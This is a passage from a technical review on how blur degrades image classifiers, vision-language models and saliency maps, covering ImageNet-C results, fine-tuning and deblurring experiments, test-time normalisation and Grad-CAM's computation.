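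ResNet-50 is roughly twice as accurate as AlexNet on three of the four blurs. But its accuracy drops more on average from sharp to blurred photographs, by 41 points compared with 37 for AlexNet. By the relative measure, which compares these drops directly, ResNet-50's drop is 97% of AlexNet's on defocus blur, 107% on motion blur, 110% on zoom blur and 126% on glass blur. Most of the gain on blurred photographs therefore came from better accuracy in general, as it did on the benchmark as a whole.

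Network design also affected accuracy. VGG-19 is more accurate than ResNet-18 on sharp photographs but less accurate on all four blurs. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from more layers or parallel branches, also improved on ResNet-50 by the relative measure. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on sharp photographs, but its relative mCE is 92.8%, compared with 105.0% for ResNet-50. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich give only averages over all corruptions for these networks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to blur.

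A classifier's label can also change under blur too weak to matter to a person. In ImageNet-P's sequences, ResNet-50's label changed at about 6% of the steps for motion blur and 4% for zoom blur, a clear improvement on this measure over the older AlexNet's 9% and 6%. Over 30 steps of motion blur, 6% amounts to nearly two label changes per photograph.

### Models that learned from web-scale collections

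Liu and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2 label blurred images from ImageNet and Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from 400 million images with captions, and DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million images without labels. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it classifies an image without further training by choosing the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's embedding. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it needs a linear probe, a single layer trained on labelled images to predict classes from embeddings.

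| Top-1 accuracy | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Defocus | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

The losses range from about 4 to 10 points, far less than ResNet-50's 41. The figures may not be comparable, because Liu and colleagues averaged over their own range of blur strengths, which may not match ImageNet-C's severities.

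Which of the two models is more robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. On ImageNet, defocus lowers CLIP's accuracy by 8.3 points and DINOv2's by only 4.4. But DINOv2 makes fewer errors without blur, and defocus increases them by a third (from 13.4% to 17.8%), while CLIP's increase by about a quarter (from 31.6% to 39.9%). DINOv2 is still the better choice for blurred images because it is more accurate on them. The comparison is weaker evidence about the value of learning with or without captions, since the two models also differ in size and in how they produce a label.

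Of the nine kinds of change in the study, defocus and glass blur did the most damage to both models on ImageNet. Gaussian noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 2.4 points. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal image representations, reports instead that Gaussian noise and shot noise were the only corruptions in ImageNet-C that consistently lowered accuracy across different models, including CLIP. The results probably differ because the two studies used different strengths of noise and blur. A statement such as "CLIP is more sensitive to blur than to noise" therefore means little unless it specifies the strength of each.

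The design of the network still matters. Liu and colleagues found that the embeddings of CLIP models built on vision transformers moved less under all nine changes than those of CLIP models of similar size built on ResNets. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Tu and colleagues, who tested 84 CLIP models, also found that the image encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. A bigger model isn't reliably more stable. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the larger CLIP models' embeddings generally moved more than the smaller ones', while the larger DINOv2 model's embeddings moved less than the smaller one's.

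DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, does better still on ImageNet-C as a whole. With a linear probe, its largest version has an error score of 19.6, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2. That is far below ResNet-50's level, whether one compares it with ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% or with its plain average error of about 61%. Other recent models vary widely:

| Model | Accuracy on sharp ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-C error score, all corruptions |
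|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on sharp photographs, but its error score on corrupted ones is about 50% higher. Among these models, accuracy on sharp photographs is a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, although it was a fairly good predictor for networks in 2019. The error scores are averages over all corruption types, with no separate figures for blur, so a model could have the best score because of its results on noise and weather and still be mediocre on defocus blur. A low score may also be partly due to blurred images in a model's web-scale training data.

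Gains on general images may not carry over to specialised ones. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested models on small patches of microscope images, each centred on a cell. All of the models lost a lot of accuracy at a Gaussian blur of σ = 1.6, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Blurring before or after resizing made little difference. Large pre-trained models did better on blurred patches mainly because they had done better on sharp ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in ImageNet networks seven years earlier. It may be more persistent here because such small patches contain little coarse structure for the models to use.

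### Vision-language models

Many people now identify things in photographs by asking a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They applied 49 kinds of change to the images, including five blurs at three levels each, and left the questions unchanged. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning about figures and pictures. The main results are averages over nine models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

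Two of the five blurs were among the most damaging changes in the benchmark. These are the drops on MMBench, in percentage points, for the two families with a full breakdown:

| Blur | Family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Zoom | InternVL3.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass | Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Glass | InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

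At the high level, zoom blur also lowered Gemma's accuracy by 13.3 points and that of the Molmo models by an average of 9.7. On MMMU-Pro, it was the most damaging change for all three InternVL models. On MMBench, though, enlarging the image lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points at the high level, far more than any blur did, and elastic warping had the second-largest effect.

Glass blur does the most damage at its lowest level, where it lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, more than a drastic darkening of the image did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that shifting pixels around disrupts the small patches into which these models divide an image. The blur settings may explain the reversed order more simply. The parameter that changes between levels is the σ of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the pixels move equally far at every level, stronger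 smoothing would blend the displaced pixels together and hide some of the scrambling. In that case the scrambling causes the damage, and we can infer little about ordinary defocus from low-level glass blur.

Ordinary blur did much less harm in this benchmark. Gaussian blur and defocus rarely appear in the lists of each model's five most harmful changes, and scores on MMMU-Pro rose slightly at the lowest level of Gaussian blur, probably by chance. Motion blur at the high level lowered the InternVL models' MMBench scores by 7.3 points. The strongest defocus disc had a radius of 5 pixels, half that of ImageNet-C's strongest, and the same disc removes a smaller share of the detail if the image is larger than 224 pixels, so these results don't show that the models are largely robust to defocus.

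The drops also need a different baseline from those of an ordinary classifier. A model that guesses from the wording of the question alone can still get many answers right. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images altogether. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 46.7 points on average, from about 88% to about 41%, and on MMMU-Pro by only 11.9 points. They therefore divide each drop by the benefit that the model gets from having the image:

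relative corruption error = (accuracy on unaltered images − accuracy on altered images) / (accuracy on unaltered images − accuracy without images).

This differs from the relative CE of ImageNet-C, despite the similar name. Strong zoom blur removes 24.7% of the benefit of the image on MMBench and 77.6% on MMMU-Pro, even though the raw drop in accuracy is smaller on MMMU-Pro's reasoning questions.

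Small differences in these results are uncertain. Saxena and colleagues fixed all the random settings and argue that a reversed order of severity therefore reflects how the models behave, not sampling variance. Fixing the settings removes the randomness in the corruptions, but with only 532 questions, the choice of questions could easily account for a drop of one or two points in a single model. The reversal for glass blur on MMBench is better supported because it appears in two model families, but the two results are not independent, since all the models answered the same 869 questions.

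The benchmark also gives a blur score in the style of ImageNet-C, with Gemma as the reference. Comparing it with each model's errors on unaltered images, also as a percentage of Gemma's, shows how much of the score comes from general accuracy:

| Model | Errors on unaltered images, relative to Gemma | Errors on blurred images, relative to Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 71% |
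| InternVL3.5-8B | 74% | 81% |
| Molmo2-8B | 79% | 80% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 93% | 101% |

The scores in the two columns are close, and the models rank in the same order in both, except that Molmo2-8B and InternVL3.5-8B swap places by one point. Most of the difference between these models on blurred images therefore comes from how well they answer questions about any image. The small InternVL models do somewhat worse on blur than their general accuracy would suggest. All the models are open and have 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

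### Comparison with people

In the human test most directly relevant to blur, Dodge and Karam found that people named dog breeds in blurred photographs more accurately than networks did. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people were more accurate even than networks fine-tuned on blur. This is a stronger result than beating networks trained only on sharp photographs, whose failures could be explained by a lack of training on blur.

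People and networks faced the same kinds of blur at the same σ values, but their viewing conditions differed in other ways. Participants saw sharper versions of an image only until they answered correctly, so anyone shown another version could infer that their last answer was wrong. By then they had also spent longer looking at the picture, while a network processes each version on its own. The extra time probably helps, since *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time* found that people need longer to recognise things in blurred images. Dodge and Karam also had little control over screens or viewing distance because the experiment was online.

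Other differences favoured the networks. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, whereas the participants had only a few examples of each breed. It is unclear whether the differences favoured the people or the networks overall. A stricter comparison would give people one brief look at each photograph, at a single level of blur and from a fixed distance.

Another well-known comparison, by Geirhos and colleagues in 2017, is less useful here because its images were noisy or elastically deformed, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich. It found that people and networks make different mistakes, and that fine-tuning a network on one kind of damage does not prepare it for another. Both findings could well hold for blur, but the study did not test blur.

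Hendrycks and Dietterich go further and call the supposedly superhuman classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman". They base this on the relative scores and did not have people label ImageNet-C, so there is no human score to compare with ResNet-50's 39% on defocus. People would probably have beaten that figure by a wide margin at the lower severities, but this is less clear at the highest. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, which makes classification impractical. If this is right, some of the errors that ImageNet-C counts against a network are on photographs that no person could label either.

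The networks that people outperformed in 2017 were also much weaker than today's. ImageNet-C errors have fallen enough since ResNet-50 that the human lead on blurred photographs may have narrowed or disappeared, at least for categories as broad as "dog" or "bus". Neither Dodge and Karam's result nor an ImageNet-C average can show whether this has happened. The average includes eleven corruptions besides blur and has no human baseline.

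## Why blur causes errors, and what training on blurred images repairs

A network could fail on blurred photographs for three reasons. The blur may have removed the information that identifies the object. The information may still be there, but in a form that the network's architecture can't use. Or the architecture may be able to use it, but the network may have learned only from sharp photographs. Training on blurred photographs can fix this third problem, but it can't restore information that the blur removed.

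### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested these explanations by fine-tuning VGG-16. They kept its architecture, started from the published weights, and trained it for three more passes through ImageNet's training photographs. They blurred each photograph with a kernel from a chosen set, or left it sharp, and then cut out a random 224-pixel square. They also varied the size of the photographs slightly before blurring, so that objects varied in size but each kernel kept the same width in the network's input.

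They fine-tuned five versions, each on a different mix of images. The mix for the camera-shake version included 20% sharp images and used 10,000 random paths, none from the test set. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256.

| Test images | No fine-tuning | Sharp + radius 4 | Sharp + radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sharp + radius 8 | Radius 8 only | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
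| Disc, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Disc, radius 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Before fine-tuning, a disc blur of radius 8 reduced VGG-16's accuracy by 30 points. Training on the mix of four radii recovered 26 of those points and lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by only 0.3 points. Training on radius 8 alone brought accuracy on that blur to 88.4%, about three points below the best result on sharp photographs. Information lost to the blur can therefore explain at most about three of the 30 points, and probably fewer, since longer training might have recovered more.

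This estimate has two limits. Top-5 accuracy counts a blurred terrier as correct if the right breed is among five guesses, so the blur may have removed more breed-level detail than the figures show. The blur was also moderate, about half as wide as ImageNet-C's strongest defocus.

The network trained only on radius 8 blur provides even stronger evidence that unfamiliar images are the problem. A sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred version, because blurring it produces that version. Yet this network labelled only 16.1% of sharp photographs correctly, compared with 88.4% of blurred ones. The same architecture reaches 91% on sharp photographs with other weights, so a mismatch between training and test images can by itself lower accuracy by more than 70 points.

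The architecture may still account for a small part of the errors. Without fine-tuning, accuracy at radius 8 was 38 points lower at scale 512 than at scale 256, although enlarging a photograph removes no information. When Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each scale, the difference fell to 5.5 points, with accuracy of 81.5% at scale 512 and 87.0% at scale 256. The remaining difference may arise because VGG-16's kernels cover only 3 × 3 pixels, so the network needs more layers to span an edge that blur has widened. Three passes of training may also have been too few at scale 512, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy on sharp photographs by almost three points.

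Fine-tuning also made the network more confident on blurred images. At radius 8, the average entropy of its predictions fell from 3.80 to 1.66, equivalent to an even split among about 5 classes instead of 45. On sharp photographs, it barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.12. The network's confidence still matched its accuracy on average, although training on correct labels could have made it overconfident. The cross-entropy at radius 8 was 1.68, almost the same as the entropy.

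Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned their segmentation network, which labels every pixel, in the same way, but it improved less than the classifiers did. Its overlap score at radius 8 rose from 23.1% to 43.0%, still far below the 70.0% it had reached on sharp photographs. Near the boundaries between classes, the score rose from 13.2% to 30.5%. They think that blur harms segmentation more fundamentally because it mixes the colours of neighbouring objects where the network has to separate them. Lost information is a more plausible explanation for the errors here than in classification.

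### Blur types missing from the training images

A real camera's blur is rarely known in advance, so it matters whether training on one blur helps with another. In these experiments, training on discs of four radii raised accuracy on camera shake by 12 points but lowered it on horizontal motion by almost three. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the drop to the direction of the blur. A disc weakens fine detail in every direction, whereas horizontal motion leaves vertical detail intact. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail may no longer use the detail that remains.

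Training on camera shake generalized much better to other blurs. It raised accuracy by five points on horizontal motion and by 21 points on a disc of radius 8, although the training images contained neither. This version averaged 87.6% over the table's five rows, compared with 85.7% for the mix of discs and 77.1% without fine-tuning. Some of the random shake paths are nearly straight and others curl up into a blob, so together they probably resemble both motion and defocus. When the camera is unknown, training on varied kernels is better than training on many strengths of a single kernel.

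Training on weak blur did little for strong blur. The network trained on sharp photographs and radius 4 gained six points at radius 8, a fifth of the points lost to blur. This is generalisation between degrees of blur, as Vasiljevic and colleagues say, but it is limited. Training on radius 8 recovered a larger share of the loss at radius 4, four of nine points.

### Deblurring first

A system could also leave the network as it is and sharpen the photograph before classifying it. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave this approach the best possible conditions by supplying the true blur kernel, which a real system would have to estimate. The deblurring method that they used reverses the blur with the help of statistics from small patches of natural images. They tested it on ten validation photographs per class, with a disc blur of radius 8:

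| Network | Photographs | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sharp | 90.6% |
| Original | Blurred | 61.6% |
| Original | Blurred, then deblurred | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned on sharp images and four radii | Blurred | 87.2% |
| Fine-tuned on radius 8 only | Blurred | 88.3% |

Deblurring the images and fine-tuning the network recover nearly the same amount of accuracy. Because deblurring leaves the original network's weights unchanged, this is separate evidence that most of the information survives the blur. The deblurring method adds general knowledge of what photographs look like, but it has no access to the labels, so it can't supply the object's class.

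Deblurring is most fairly compared with the network fine-tuned on radius 8 only, since both require knowing the kernel. The fine-tuned network is 1.3 points better. The network trained on four radii does about as well as deblurring, and using it doesn't require knowing which of those blurs an image has. Deblurring also took about four minutes per photograph on a graphics processor in 2016, or four weeks for the 10,000 test photographs. A faster method would still help less if the kernel were estimated incorrectly.

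### Where the repair happens in the network

Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared the internal responses of VGG-16 to a sharp photograph and to its blurred copy, at five stages of the network. At each position in the feature maps, they wrote a 1 for every feature with a positive response and a 0 for every other feature, then calculated the share of digits that differed between the two photographs. If the sharp photograph gives 1011 and the blurred one 1001, one digit in four differs, so the distance is 25%.

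The original network's responses to sharp and blurred images differed at every stage. After fine-tuning on the mix of disc blurs, they still differed in the early stages but were similar at the fifth and, to a lesser degree, the fourth. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that the early layers may cover too small an area of the image to recognise blur, or that blur may be easier to ignore once the features correspond to whole parts of objects.

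They conclude that the network became robust by learning features that blur doesn't change. This is plausible, but they show the comparison for only one photograph. Any network that gives nearly the same class probabilities for both copies must have similar responses somewhere before its output, so the more informative finding is that the responses converge so late.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured the stability of features in a ResNet-18 without any training on corrupted images. For a feature z and an image x, with ẑ and x̂ as their corrupted versions, they computed

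change = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − x̂‖,

which is the change in the feature relative to the change in the image. Under Gaussian noise and fog, the share of features with a small change fell from the early layers to the late ones, so an ordinary network seems to amplify the damage as it goes deeper. VGG-16 after fine-tuning on blur shows the opposite pattern. The two studies used different networks, corruptions and measures, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

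### Reliance on fine detail

Training teaches a network to use any pattern that helps predict the label, and in sharp photographs the textures of fur, scales and woven cloth predict labels well. Blur weakens these textures first, while an animal's outline and main colours remain visible. A network that relies mostly on fine texture therefore loses most of its evidence, even though a person can still recognise the object.

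In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that this is one cause of their errors on corrupted images. They trained a network on both ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in random artistic styles. Repainting replaces the texture and keeps the outlines, so the network has to rely more on shape.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested that network and several others on ImageNet-C. All are versions of ResNet-50, and none was trained on the benchmark's blurs. The table shows top-1 accuracy, averaged over the five severities.

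| Training method | Sharp | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39% | 27% | 39% | 36% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing inside the network | 77.0% | 40% | 29% | 38% | 39% |
| Repainted photographs added | 74.6% | 43% | 32% | 45% | 36% |
| Gaussian noise added | 75.9% | 47% | 38% | 43% | 42% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48% | 35% | 54% | 49% |
| Worst-case noise and repainted photographs | 74.1% | 41% | 39% | 46% | 37% |

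Training on repainted photographs raised accuracy by four to six points on three of the blurs, as the texture explanation predicts, but didn't raise it on zoom blur. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of texture, because repainting changes colours and contrast too, and that added variety alone might improve accuracy.

Training on noise helped more with defocus, glass and zoom blur, probably because it teaches the network to depend on coarser structure, which remains after blurring. Noise adds fine detail while blur removes it, but noise also makes a photograph's own fine patterns hard to see. Most of the contrast in photographs is in coarse patterns, while this kind of noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides the fine patterns first.

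"Fine" and "coarse" may describe the problem better than "texture" and "shape". In a close-up of a zebra, blur leaves the broad stripes visible, although they are texture, but it removes an insect's thin legs, which are part of its shape. According to Yang and colleagues, a large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper in 2024 found that several assumptions about how biases such as a preference for shape relate to robustness did not hold. Reliance on fine detail is still a good explanation for errors on blurred images, but a network that prefers shape more strongly will not necessarily do better on them.

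### The object and its background

When blur weakens the evidence from the object, the background may have more influence on the label. Joshi, Haney and colleagues (*Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*, 2024) compared how blur affects object features and scene features. They ran COCO images through two copies of ResNet-18, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They then projected the features onto two dimensions to plot them.

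Blur shifted the object features as a group away from those of the unblurred images. The scene features moved much less and stayed within their usual range. But in this comparison, Joshi and colleagues blurred only the box around the object. As they acknowledge, a network that mainly uses the background should change little under that kind of blur. The result therefore doesn't show that scene features are more stable when the whole photograph is blurred.

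Joshi and colleagues blurred whole photographs to test accuracy. They combined the features from both networks, added two convolutional layers and a classifier, and trained these new parts on 24 COCO classes. The combined network was more accurate on blurred images than a classifier using either set of features alone, especially when the classes came from different settings, such as dogs, aeroplanes and toilets. They report these results only as curves.

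The background may not account for the whole improvement, because the combined network also had two new trainable convolutional layers. In the two single-network classifiers, only the last layer was trainable. Joining two copies of the object network in the same way would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra layers.

There is better evidence that backgrounds contain information about the class. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with software, under human supervision. Six representative networks still guessed the missing object's class correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The highest top-5 accuracy among all 35 models in the study was about 40%. About a quarter of the wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to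 the right one.

Bersch and colleagues also did the reverse, placing objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, which lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When they pasted objects into other scenes, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least fitting backgrounds than on the most fitting ones. Models of very different designs, including CLIP, showed the same decline.

None of these images were blurred, so applying these findings to blur is an inference. Uniform blur affects the background as well as the object, but large areas of colour are coarse patterns, so blue water or a green field can survive a blur that erases a fish's scales. The background may then help the network keep the right label for a fish photographed in water, but push it towards a wrong one if the fish is on a kitchen table.

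### Training on other kinds of altered images

AugMix performed best in Rusak and colleagues' comparison on every blur except glass blur. It applies several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours, to a training photograph and averages the results. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 9 points on defocus blur and 15 points on motion blur, without reducing accuracy on sharp photographs.

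However, the motion and zoom blurs may not have been entirely new to this network. Motion blur averages shifted copies of a photograph, and ImageNet-C makes zoom blur by averaging enlarged copies. AugMix averages shifted and rotated copies, so its images must sometimes look similar. Rusak and colleagues likewise point out that JPEG damage resembles the effect of AugMix's operation for reducing the number of colours. The nine-point gain on defocus is probably a better guide to how much AugMix helps with an unfamiliar blur.

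Training on Gaussian noise is simpler. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 with strong noise added to half of the images. Accuracy depended heavily on the noise strength, which they chose by comparing results on ImageNet-C itself, so the accuracy in the table is slightly inflated. They also trained a second network to produce the noise that caused the most classification errors. Training on this noise and on repainted photographs gave the best average accuracy over all 15 corruptions, 53% compared with AugMix's 48%. On the four blurs alone, though, it averaged 41%, compared with 46.5% for AugMix.

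Making a network more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. In the same study, adversarial training, which protects a network against tiny changes designed to fool it, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on defocus blur from 39% to 21%, although it raised accuracy on glass blur from 27% to 31%.

None of these methods brings accuracy on blurred images close to its level on sharp photographs. Defocus lowers the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 37 points, and AugMix recovers about a quarter of that, whereas fine-tuning on the right discs recovered almost nine tenths of the accuracy VGG-16 had lost. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since ImageNet-C's discs are larger and its score counts only the top prediction. Even so, someone who knows that a camera will produce defocus should probably include it in the training images.

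### Blur that varies across the image

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) describes R-Blur, a method modelled on the human eye, which sees sharply only near the point it is looking at. R-Blur adds noise to the image, then blurs it and fades its colours more and more with distance from a chosen point, up to a Gaussian blur of σ = 10.9. During training, the points are chosen at random. At test time, a model of human gaze picks five points in each photograph, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

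R-Blur thus blurs every test image too, even those already blurred. This should make existing blur matter less away from the chosen point. Where the method adds blur of σ = 10, a photograph that already had σ = 4 ends up at √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, while a sharp photograph ends up at 10. Existing blur is not masked in this way around the chosen point, where R-Blur adds little or no blur.

On ImageNet photographs with 17 types of corruption, R-Blur raised accuracy from 33.6% to 39.0%. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 70.3% to 60.5%, a large loss for a camera that is usually in focus. Shah and Raj excluded Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise from the test because they resemble R-Blur's own operations. The test included the other four blurs, but their results appear only in a chart that pools them, so there is no separate figure for defocus or motion blur.

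It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the blur. Shah and Raj removed the components one at a time and tested each version against adversarial attacks. Noise during training contributed most, followed by position-dependent blur. Replacing the position-dependent blur with a uniform blur of σ = 10.5 helped very little and lowered accuracy on clean images, which is consistent with VGG-16's poor results after training on a single strong blur. Shah and Raj did not repeat this comparison for ordinary corruptions, but in Rusak and colleagues' study, training on noise alone improved accuracy on all four blurs.

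They argue that a better choice of points could remove most of the loss on clean images. When they tried 49 points per photograph and counted the photograph as correct if any of them gave the right label, accuracy came within two percentage points of the ordinary network's. This test is too generous, since almost any classifier would score higher with 49 attempts, and a real system would have to choose among them without access to the right label.

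### Adjusting the network at test time

Some methods need no new training at all. Many convolutional networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using an average μ and a standard deviation s recorded during training:

normalised value = (response − μ) / s.

Blur weakens the responses of features that detect edges, so the recorded mean μ and standard deviation s no longer match them. Suppose a feature has μ = 2 and s = 1 on sharp photographs, and blur halves its responses, giving them a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalising with the recorded values centres the responses on −1 instead of 0. The next step in the network usually sets negative values to zero. If the responses follow a bell curve, only about 2% remain, compared with half on sharp photographs. Recomputing μ and s from the blurred photographs moves the centre back to 0, so half of the responses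 remain.

This adjustment needs no labels or knowledge of the blur, so it can also be applied to blurs that were absent from training. It restores the general level of a feature's responses but can't recover a pattern that the blur has erased. It also needs a batch of similarly blurred photographs, because a mix of sharp and blurred ones gives values that fit neither well, and a single photograph may give unreliable values. Standard vision transformers normalise each image separately, so they have no recorded averages to replace.

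Yang and colleagues tested eight methods of this kind on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64 images. Updating the normalisation values alone gave an accuracy of 31.5%. Tent, which also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, reached 37.3%, and the best method, RMT, reached 42.2%. These are averages over all corruption types, with no separate result for blur. There is also no figure for the same network without adjustment, so the results can be used to compare the methods but not to measure how much each one improves accuracy.

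The original VGG-16 had low confidence in its predictions on blurred photographs, which was a fair warning of its low accuracy. An adjustment that raises confidence without using labels could remove that warning from photographs the network still misclassifies.

### Newer training methods

Suppress and Diversify, a method by Yang and colleagues, modifies the first stage of a network during the first few passes of training. It compares each feature's response to a clean image with its response to a copy with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the half of the features whose responses change least and replaces the others with copies of the kept features, made by flipping or shuffling the kernels' weights. Training then continues as usual. The method adds about 0.01% to the time of a training pass and nothing at test time.

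| Network and training | Sharp accuracy, without → with the method | ImageNet-C mCE, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7% → 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8% → 68.1% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7% → 79.5% | 66.5% → 61.5% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training recipe | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6% → 50.7% |

The method lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) by three to five points in each case and lowers accuracy on sharp photographs by about one point. But the modern training recipe alone lowers ResNet-50's mCE by ten points and raises its accuracy on sharp photographs by five. That recipe trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 90 and alters the images in more varied ways.

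Some of the gain may also be due to chance. In eight ResNet-18 runs that differed only in their random starting values, accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for the ordinary network. The largest gain was more than three times the smallest.

These scores don't show that the method helps with blur. Yang and colleagues selected the features using noise and contrast, and ImageNet-C tests both. The three noise types alone could account for a 4.3-point fall in ResNet-50's mCE if their corruption errors fell by an average of 21.5 points. A drop of that size is realistic, since Rusak and colleagues' noise training lowered these errors by about 35 points.

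Yang and colleagues also list published results for other methods on the same benchmark with ResNet-50. Dynamic sparse training, a 2025 method that keeps only some of a network's connections and changes the selection during training, reached 38.7%, slightly below the 39.2% from ordinary training. Suppress and Diversify reached 42.7%, or 46.3% with stronger changes to the training images. Rusak and colleagues measured 48.3% for AugMix's published network in 2020, so the newer methods are not clearly better than AugMix on this architecture, even on average. AugMix, at least, also has separate results for each type of blur.

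## How saliency maps are computed and where blur enters

Unlike a classifier's label, a saliency map depends on the method used to compute it as well as on the network. Blur can change the map because the network responds differently to the blurred photograph, or because a step of the method works differently on blurred pixels. People who compare the maps for a sharp photograph and its blurred copy usually want to learn about the network, so they need to know how much of the change the method can produce.

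### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains one class at a time. The user chooses a class c, such as "fish", and runs the photograph through the network. Grad-CAM then uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, whose features correspond to parts of objects but still have a position in the image.

Each feature map, or channel, gets a weight for how much it matters to the class. The gradient ∂y/∂A(i, j) is the amount by which the class score y would change per unit of change in the channel's response A at position (i, j). The weight of channel k is the average of this gradient over all Z positions:

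α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over i, j of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j).

Blur can change these weights in some architectures but not others. A ResNet averages each final feature map over all positions and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The gradient of this sum is constant, so the weights are the same for every photograph, sharp or blurred. VGG-16 has further layers between the feature maps and the scores, and blur can switch units in those layers on or off, which changes the weights.

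The map also depends on which score is used to compute the gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues use the raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues write the formula with the probability. With only two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. If blur lowers p from 0.99 to 0.6, this factor rises from about 0.01 to 0.24, so the unscaled map can become 24 times as strong just because the network is less certain.

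The next step adds up the channels and sets negative values to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ over k of α_k · A_k(i, j)).

Blur has its most direct effect here, by changing the activations A. Negative sums usually mark evidence for other classes, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps located objects less well when negative sums were kept. But setting them to zero allows a region to light up without containing any more evidence for the class. Suppose that in one cell of the "fish" map, the water next to an angler adds 0.5 and the angler's arm subtracts 0.6. The sum is negative, so the cell is dark. If blur halves the arm's contribution and leaves the water's unchanged, the sum rises to 0.2 and the cell lights up.

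The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG-16, which the program enlarges to the photograph's size by blending neighbouring values. In a 224-pixel image, each value covers a 16 × 16 pixel square. A Gaussian blur of σ = 4 moves most of the light by less than 8 pixels, so smearing an object's outline can't by itself move a bright spot across the picture. If the spot moves from a fish to a man some distance away, the network's responses must have changed.

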